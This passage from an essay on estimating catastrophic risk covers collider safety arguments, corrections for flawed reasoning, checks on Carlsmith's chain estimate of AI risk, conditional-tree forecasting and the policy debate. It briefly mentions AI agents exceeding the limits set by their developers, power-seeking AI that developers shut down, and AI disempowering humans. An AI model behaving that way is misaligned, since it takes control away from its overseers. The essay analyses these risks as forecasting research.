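Tegmark and Bostrom had already thanked Kent and two others for finding loopholes in their first version. So careful readers found problems in both 1999 papers, then in the reasoning those papers shared, and then in the repair. This suggests that the chance of a flaw in a single argument of this kind is higher than 1 in 1,000. None of the mistakes gave a positive reason to think RHIC was dangerous, which is some evidence that P(X given not A) is low.

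### Three arguments that back each other up

The question of black holes came up again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, because some theories with extra dimensions of space imply that it could make microscopic ones. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave several reasons not to worry, which Ord and colleagues group into three successive arguments. The second and third each start from the assumption that the previous one has failed.

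The first is that such black holes would evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. Giddings and Mangano accept that his original derivation had weak points, but several independent derivations reach the same result.

The second argument assumes that black holes don't evaporate and relies on their electric charge. Most would start out charged. Cosmic rays would also make them, and because matter slows charged particles, the earth or the Sun would have captured many over billions of years. Since both still exist, only neutral black holes could be a danger. Those made by cosmic rays could pass through the earth and Sun harmlessly, while the slower ones made by a collider could be dangerous. But a black hole would lose its charge through a process that depends on quantum principles like those behind evaporation.

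The third argument allows for stable, neutral black holes and rests on a calculation of how fast they would grow. Their growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity starts to show the effect of the extra dimensions. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any damage. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, very dense stars that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

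The strangelet argument needs every step to hold, whereas here any one of the three arguments is enough. An argument with thirty steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, has about a 1 in 300 chance of failing. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, have only a one in a million chance of all failing, even though each is a hundred times more likely to fail than one of the steps.

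That calculation assumes independence, and as with reactor safeguards, a single shared mistake could defeat all three.

The first two arguments share a foundation, but in this case that strengthens the case for safety. A black hole would be dangerous only if it kept its mass and still lost its charge. It would keep its mass if the quantum effects behind evaporation failed, but it would probably lose its charge through closely related effects. If our understanding of both is wrong in the same way, the black hole stays charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun shows that it is harmless. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which one effect works without the other. They don't rule out that possibility completely, because a black hole sheds charge outside its boundary, while evaporation involves the boundary itself.

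The third argument is less redundant than it looks. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, either slow growth or the survival of white dwarfs is enough, but shorter distances depend on slow growth and longer ones on white dwarfs. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provide some backup for both. If the danger were real, they would also have been destroyed, unless the fastest cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and high-energy cosmic neutrinos are missing or behave unexpectedly.

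These arguments also apply only to the machine they were written for. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the more energetic collisions of lead nuclei at the LHC. That turns 2 in a billion a year into roughly 1 in 10,000, and they recommended looking for better arguments. For black holes, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. They improved the method for calculating how many black holes the earth would capture, and they considered previously unstudied ways for black holes to form in space. Such work extends the argument to a new case and gives other physicists a chance to find mistakes in the old one.

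### Can anyone know the risk if the argument is wrong?

The term P(X given not A) is a probability for what happens when our best reasoning has failed, so it is hard to see where an estimate of it could come from. Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea of its value. The answer depends on it almost completely:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Corrected risk, for a reported 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
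|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

They respond by working backwards from the risk we would accept. The destruction of the earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If we would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the LHC, the risk of destruction has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume that without an argument.

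I think this puts too much of the burden on one unknown number.

A mistake in one of the three arguments about black holes would not invalidate the other two. Even if all three failed, the LHC would still have to be able to make black holes for a catastrophe to happen, and Giddings and Mangano say most physicists consider that somewhat unlikely. An analyst can therefore break P(X given not A) into a chain of separate probabilities, and 0.15% may not be so bold an estimate. Ord and colleagues are right that somebody has to argue for such an estimate, because a safety report that only concludes there is "no risk" doesn't include that argument.

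Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. Dar and colleagues put the chance of one loophole in their argument at about 10^−49 by assuming that nature's parameters were equally likely to take any value in a huge range. If there is a one in a trillion chance that this assumption is badly wrong, the 10^−49 figure is no longer useful.

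### Does the method forbid everything?

No argument is certain, so one could object that the formula prohibits even dropping a pencil, in case it destroys the world in some unknown way. Ord and colleagues answer that we know of no mechanism by which dropping a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for a pencil, but people have described a specific mechanism by which a collider could cause a disaster, so the risks of running it and of not running it no longer look equal.

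The objection is stronger when the acceptable risk is extremely low. Kent argues that consistency with radiation safety rules would require a risk of at most 10^−15 a year, even if we ignore future generations. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly risk in the case where it is flawed would have to be below one in 100 billion. Hardly any argument about new physics could show that. Anyone who accepts both Kent's standard and the formula has to give up a good deal of research or find several independent arguments for each experiment.

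*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous loss. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny. That is true of many of these estimates, but a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million would say that the size of the probability is the point in dispute.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value. In their example, the risk is then

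0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 = about 1 in 10 million

This is a tenth of their corrected figure but still a hundred times the report's. Someone who is 99% sure they are wrong would estimate the risk at about 1 in 100 million.

### Arguments for near-certain doom

Doubt about an argument raises the estimate in these cases only because the reported risks are so small that almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues note that the situation is symmetric, so the same doubt lowers an estimate close to 100%. Suppose a reader would put the risk from AI at 10% without any of the following arguments, and thinks each has a 10% chance of being flawed:

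| Argument's conclusion | After the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.00002% (Thorstad's review of Carlsmith) | 1% |
| 5% (Carlsmith in 2021) | 5.5% |
| 99.9% (an invented argument for doom) | 90.9% |

Allowing for a flawed argument raises Thorstad's figure about 50,000-fold and barely changes Carlsmith's. In the argument for doom, the probability of doom falls by only nine percentage points, but the chance of survival rises about ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9.1%, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether safety work is hopeless. A smaller chance of a flaw is appropriate if Thorstad and Carlsmith had already allowed for errors in their own reasoning.

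Someone who believes in near-certain doom can answer as Giddings and Mangano did, with a second argument that would be enough if the first failed. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both fail, and the reader's estimate goes back up to 99%. But if both arguments assume, for example, that training can't give an AI system the goals its developers intend, a mistake in that assumption would make both fail, and the second argument would add very little.

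## Checking, updating and reporting a finished estimate

Nobody can say very precisely how likely a whole argument is to be flawed, but many ordinary mistakes in a chain estimate are easy to find. After multiplying the links, an analyst can run five checks on the result, in this order:

| Check | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| 1. Multiply the stated links again | A slip, rounding, or a figure that someone revised without revising the rest |
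| 2. Compare the product with a direct estimate | If the direct estimate is higher, missing routes or links that are too low; if it is lower, a contradiction |
| 3. Start again by listing the ways to survive | Futures that the analyst forgot or counted twice |
| 4. Change one link at a time | A result that depends mostly on one poorly supported link |
| 5. Look for a past record that fits any link | A link that needs specific reasons to be so high or so low |

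### Running the checks

The analyst should write down a direct estimate before seeing the product of the links, so that the product doesn't influence it. The direct estimate can reasonably be higher, because the catastrophe may happen by a route outside the chain. Suppose the links multiply to 2% but the direct estimate is 10%. The other eight percentage points must come from the 98% of futures in which some premise fails, so about one in twelve of those futures must end in catastrophe. If the analyst can name other routes that together are that likely, the estimate should include them. If not, either the probability of some link is too low or the direct estimate is too high.

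A direct estimate below the product is always a mistake, because a catastrophe can't be less likely than one particular way of reaching it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original figure. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), used survey software that checked for this contradiction and asked people to revise. The forecasters often made the mistake at first, although nearly all of them were officially superforecasters.

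To redo the estimate starting from survival, the analyst lists the ways things could turn out well and gives each a probability. Suppose the chain gives a 5% risk, and the analyst puts 35% on nobody building dangerous systems, 35% on people building them safely, and 15% on people keeping unsafe ones under control. These four probabilities add up to 90%. Until the analyst classifies the futures that make up the other 10%, the risk could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

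Because the links multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the product by a tenth. The most important link is therefore the one that could reasonably move furthest. This table changes one of Carlsmith's six premises at a time, first to 100% and then to the median answer of the superforecasters who reviewed them:

| Premise changed | Carlsmith's figure | Result if the premise is certain | Result with the superforecasters' figure |
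|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| 4. Large failures | 65% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

Premise 5, whether humans would regain control, affects the result most. Changing it alone moves the result from 0.6% to 12.8%, so further research on it is worth more than further research on companies' incentives.

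The last check is usually the hardest because, as Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) points out, the worst catastrophes have no past record. But there may be a record for a single link in the chain, as there is for laboratory infections. If the analyst's figure is a thousand times lower than the recorded rate, the analyst should have specific reasons that together account for the difference.

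### When a premise comes true

If Carlsmith's first premise turns out to be true, its 65% becomes 100% and his estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the second is also true, the estimate rises to 9.9%. Adding the third raises it to 25%, the fourth to 38% and the fifth to 95%. If any premise is false, this chain of premises contributes nothing to the estimate, and any remaining risk comes from alternative routes.

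These figures are correct only if the later links were properly conditional from the start and we have learned nothing else. The second condition hardly ever holds, because we can't find out that a premise is true without also finding out when and how. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise is a weighted average of 55% if APS systems arrive early, before researchers have had much time, and 30% if they arrive late, with a 40% chance of an early arrival. If they arrive early and the incentives are strong, his overall estimate should be 13.6%, not 9.9%.

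Years that pass without the predicted development are also evidence. If we spread his 65% evenly over 2021 to 2070 and nobody can build such systems by 2045, the probability of the first premise falls to about 48% and the overall estimate falls to 3.8%.

So far, AI progress has mostly affected the first two premises. Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised programs might do the work of general agents, but companies now sell general AI agents that plan and carry out tasks themselves. Raising both premises to 90% gives an estimate of 8%.

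In 2026 there were also incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set. These are evidence about alignment, but they don't settle the fourth premise, which requires deployed systems to do about a trillion dollars of damage. An incident that cost $100 million would be a ten-thousandth of that. If such incidents are twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't, the probability of the third premise rises from 40% to 57%. With the first two premises treated as certain, this raises the estimate from 9.9% to 14%. But the incidents may also make developers and governments more careful. If that lowers the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, the estimate falls back to 9.8%. The factor of two and the 45% are both guesses, so it isn't clear whether the incidents should raise or lower the total.

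### Choosing questions that will settle something

It may be decades before anyone can settle the later premises of a chain about 2070. McCaslin and colleagues therefore looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewers usually asked for a series of events at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

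The result is a conditional tree, which branches on whether each event happens. In a chain, the calculation stops at the first false premise, but in a tree both branches continue to the final question, so the tree includes catastrophes that happen without the expected warning.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precisely defined questions. One expert's worry about AI locking many people "out of control of their own destiny" became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, kept 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or done one of several similar things. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a small set for superforecasters and 11 experts to consider more carefully.

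An informative event is one that is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. If p is the current estimate and q the new one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

D(q) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of a question is the average of D over its two answers, weighted by their probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues report this as a percentage of the maximum, which a question reaches only if its answer settles the final question.

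For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, of the lockout at 0.5%, and of extinction after a lockout at 10%. Half of the 0.1% therefore comes from futures with a lockout, and without one the estimate would fall to 0.05%. For this person, the question scores 25% of the maximum. The average for the eight superforecasters was 3.55%, and nearly nine-tenths of that came from this one person.

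| Event | Score, superforecasters | Score, experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI locks many people out of money, voting or movement | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
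| By 2070, AI spending is high and safety efforts are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from a forecasting site) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites. A question about chess-playing language models scored almost zero. The comparison favored the interview questions, though, because the popular ones weren't written for this purpose.

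The results give less hope of settling the argument soon. The experts put the risk at 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. For the experts, questions due by 2030 scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for later ones. Even the best early question would settle only about 1% of the experts' uncertainty.

The two groups can also interpret the same event differently. The experts found a world without capable, aligned AI in 2070 alarming, but the superforecasters found it slightly reassuring, perhaps because such a world might not have any very capable AI.

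The experts thought a lockout would raise the risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised, because a warning might frighten governments into action. A member of the team replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have doubted that this type of warning would provoke much response. In a related project by the institute, a similar group of worried participants said that a series of increasingly deadly incidents would lower their estimates. A forecast about a "warning shot" therefore has to specify how much damage the incident does.

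Seven superforecasters later judged all sixteen combinations of four events. Their average risk estimate was about eleven times higher if all four happened, and about a third as high if none did. Before any of the events, their average estimate was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or the exercise itself, may have changed their minds. But those two changes could raise the group's average only to about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from averaging the scenarios' probabilities and the risks within them separately, which has the same drawback as pooling a chain link by link.

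The scores measure how much people say they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people again as the 2030 questions are settled. They also put some of the questions on public forecasting sites. Anyone can use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast four of the events and the risk of extinction given each.

### Ways to report the result

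| Form | Carlsmith's estimate in this form | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | 5% | Hides the doubt, and people go on quoting it after its author has changed his mind |
| A range | 0.1% to 40% | Often too wide to decide anything, and doesn't show which values are likely |
| The links without a product | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | Readers may accept every link without noticing what they imply together |
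| Words | "Significant risk" | Readers understand the words differently |

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they communicated his views better than a phrase like "significant risk". In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates resampled Carlsmith's premises and preferred a diagram of the whole distribution to his own headline figure of 1.6%. The diagram is more informative, but people will mostly quote the 1.6%.

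A 2010 paper from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives guidance on reporting confidence in "multi-step attribution", in which scientists trace an observed change to its cause through an intermediate change. The guidance came out of an expert meeting and did not go through the panel's formal review. Its example is the effect of carbon dioxide on corals. Scientists can be very confident in attributing a change in ocean chemistry to carbon dioxide, because this follows from basic physics and chemistry. They are less certain in attributing the corals' reduced ability to build skeletons to the change in chemistry, because the experimental results vary more and the sea has also been getting warmer.

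The guidance recommends giving each step its own level of confidence and then assessing the whole, which "will generally be similar to or weaker than the weakest step". For probabilities, the weakest step sets an exact upper limit, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. But "similar to" is too generous for a chain much longer than the coral example, which has only two steps. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%.

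Confidence in the evidence is also different from probability. An analyst may have excellent evidence that one link has a 5% chance of being true, and almost no evidence for an estimate of 90% on another. The rule is more useful as a limit on how firmly to state the result. Someone with good evidence for Carlsmith's first two premises and little for the fifth should report low confidence in the final estimate of 5%. The rule also applies to only one route to the catastrophe, and other routes could still make it likely.

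An analyst can avoid most of these drawbacks by reporting the links, their product and a range together, with the date of the estimate and the routes it leaves out. The analyst should also define the catastrophe, because its probability depends on how severe an event has to be to count, as Baum stresses in a paper for GCRI. A figure for "AI catastrophe" means little if it could refer to either a trillion dollars of damage or extinction.

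### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no way of reporting these estimates makes them fit for government use. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI. They don't object to the estimates as research or as a help to private companies.

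They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. One is to count similar past events, but they think nothing in the past is similar enough. Another is to deduce it from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can combine the two. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI.

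That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found ordinary speculation and no quantitative models.

They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help, because those questions are too different and because a record doesn't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that telling which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another.

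This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that the two people forecast different events, so luck hides the difference between them, and that only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. Suppose instead that both answer the same thousand questions about events with probabilities below 1%. The exaggerator expects ten of them to happen, and about five do, which is usually enough to show who forecasts better. But the objection about similarity still holds, because a thousand good forecasts about rare storms and bankruptcies would tell us little about anyone's skill at forecasting human extinction.

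Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. They also think the logarithmic score leads unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the average. When the range is skewed upward, the average is higher than the median, but it is the right figure for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

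One commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Another commenter agreed with their conclusion but thought they had missed a problem. A policy maker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and a single probability of doom already includes guesses about what people will do. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but we would still need to prepare to deflect them. For AI, it is hard even to define a world without safety measures, because companies need their products to do what customers want.

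Defenders of these forecasts reply that someone who calls a risk "negligible" has still made an estimate, but in a form that nobody can check or compare. They also value the way forecasts change. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still insisted that it wouldn't happen. The invasion came two weeks later. This record is a good argument for forecasting wars a few weeks ahead, when troops are visibly gathering, but a much weaker one for forecasting extinction by 2100.

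Even unreliable estimates can settle some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by a tenth. If the probability of the disaster is 0.4%, the measure is worth up to $400 million, and if it is 3%, up to $3 billion. People who hold these two views can agree to pay $300 million and to refuse $5 billion. They need a better estimate only if the price is between $400 million and $3 billion. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to choose policies that make sense over a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But someone has to specify the range before anyone can tell whether a policy makes sense across it.

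Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record, provided that the milestone is meaningful. They agree with the 96% chance that Metaculus gave of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but think it matters little because the question defines parity by performance in graduate exams.

### Better and worse versions of the same method

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject a whole class of estimates, Beard and colleagues compare the methods used to make them. They collected 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and judged each method on how rigorous it is, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found no single best method. Their strongest criticism is that researchers often keep citing claims from poor versions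 of a method when better ones exist.

Baum replied that better analyses would take large investments, and that rigorous methods are harder for most researchers to use. The conditional trees, for example, took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions to produce a handful of useful ones. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off but argue that the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. Some improvements take very little effort, such as multiplying a chain estimate's links again before quoting it and checking whether its author has since changed the number.
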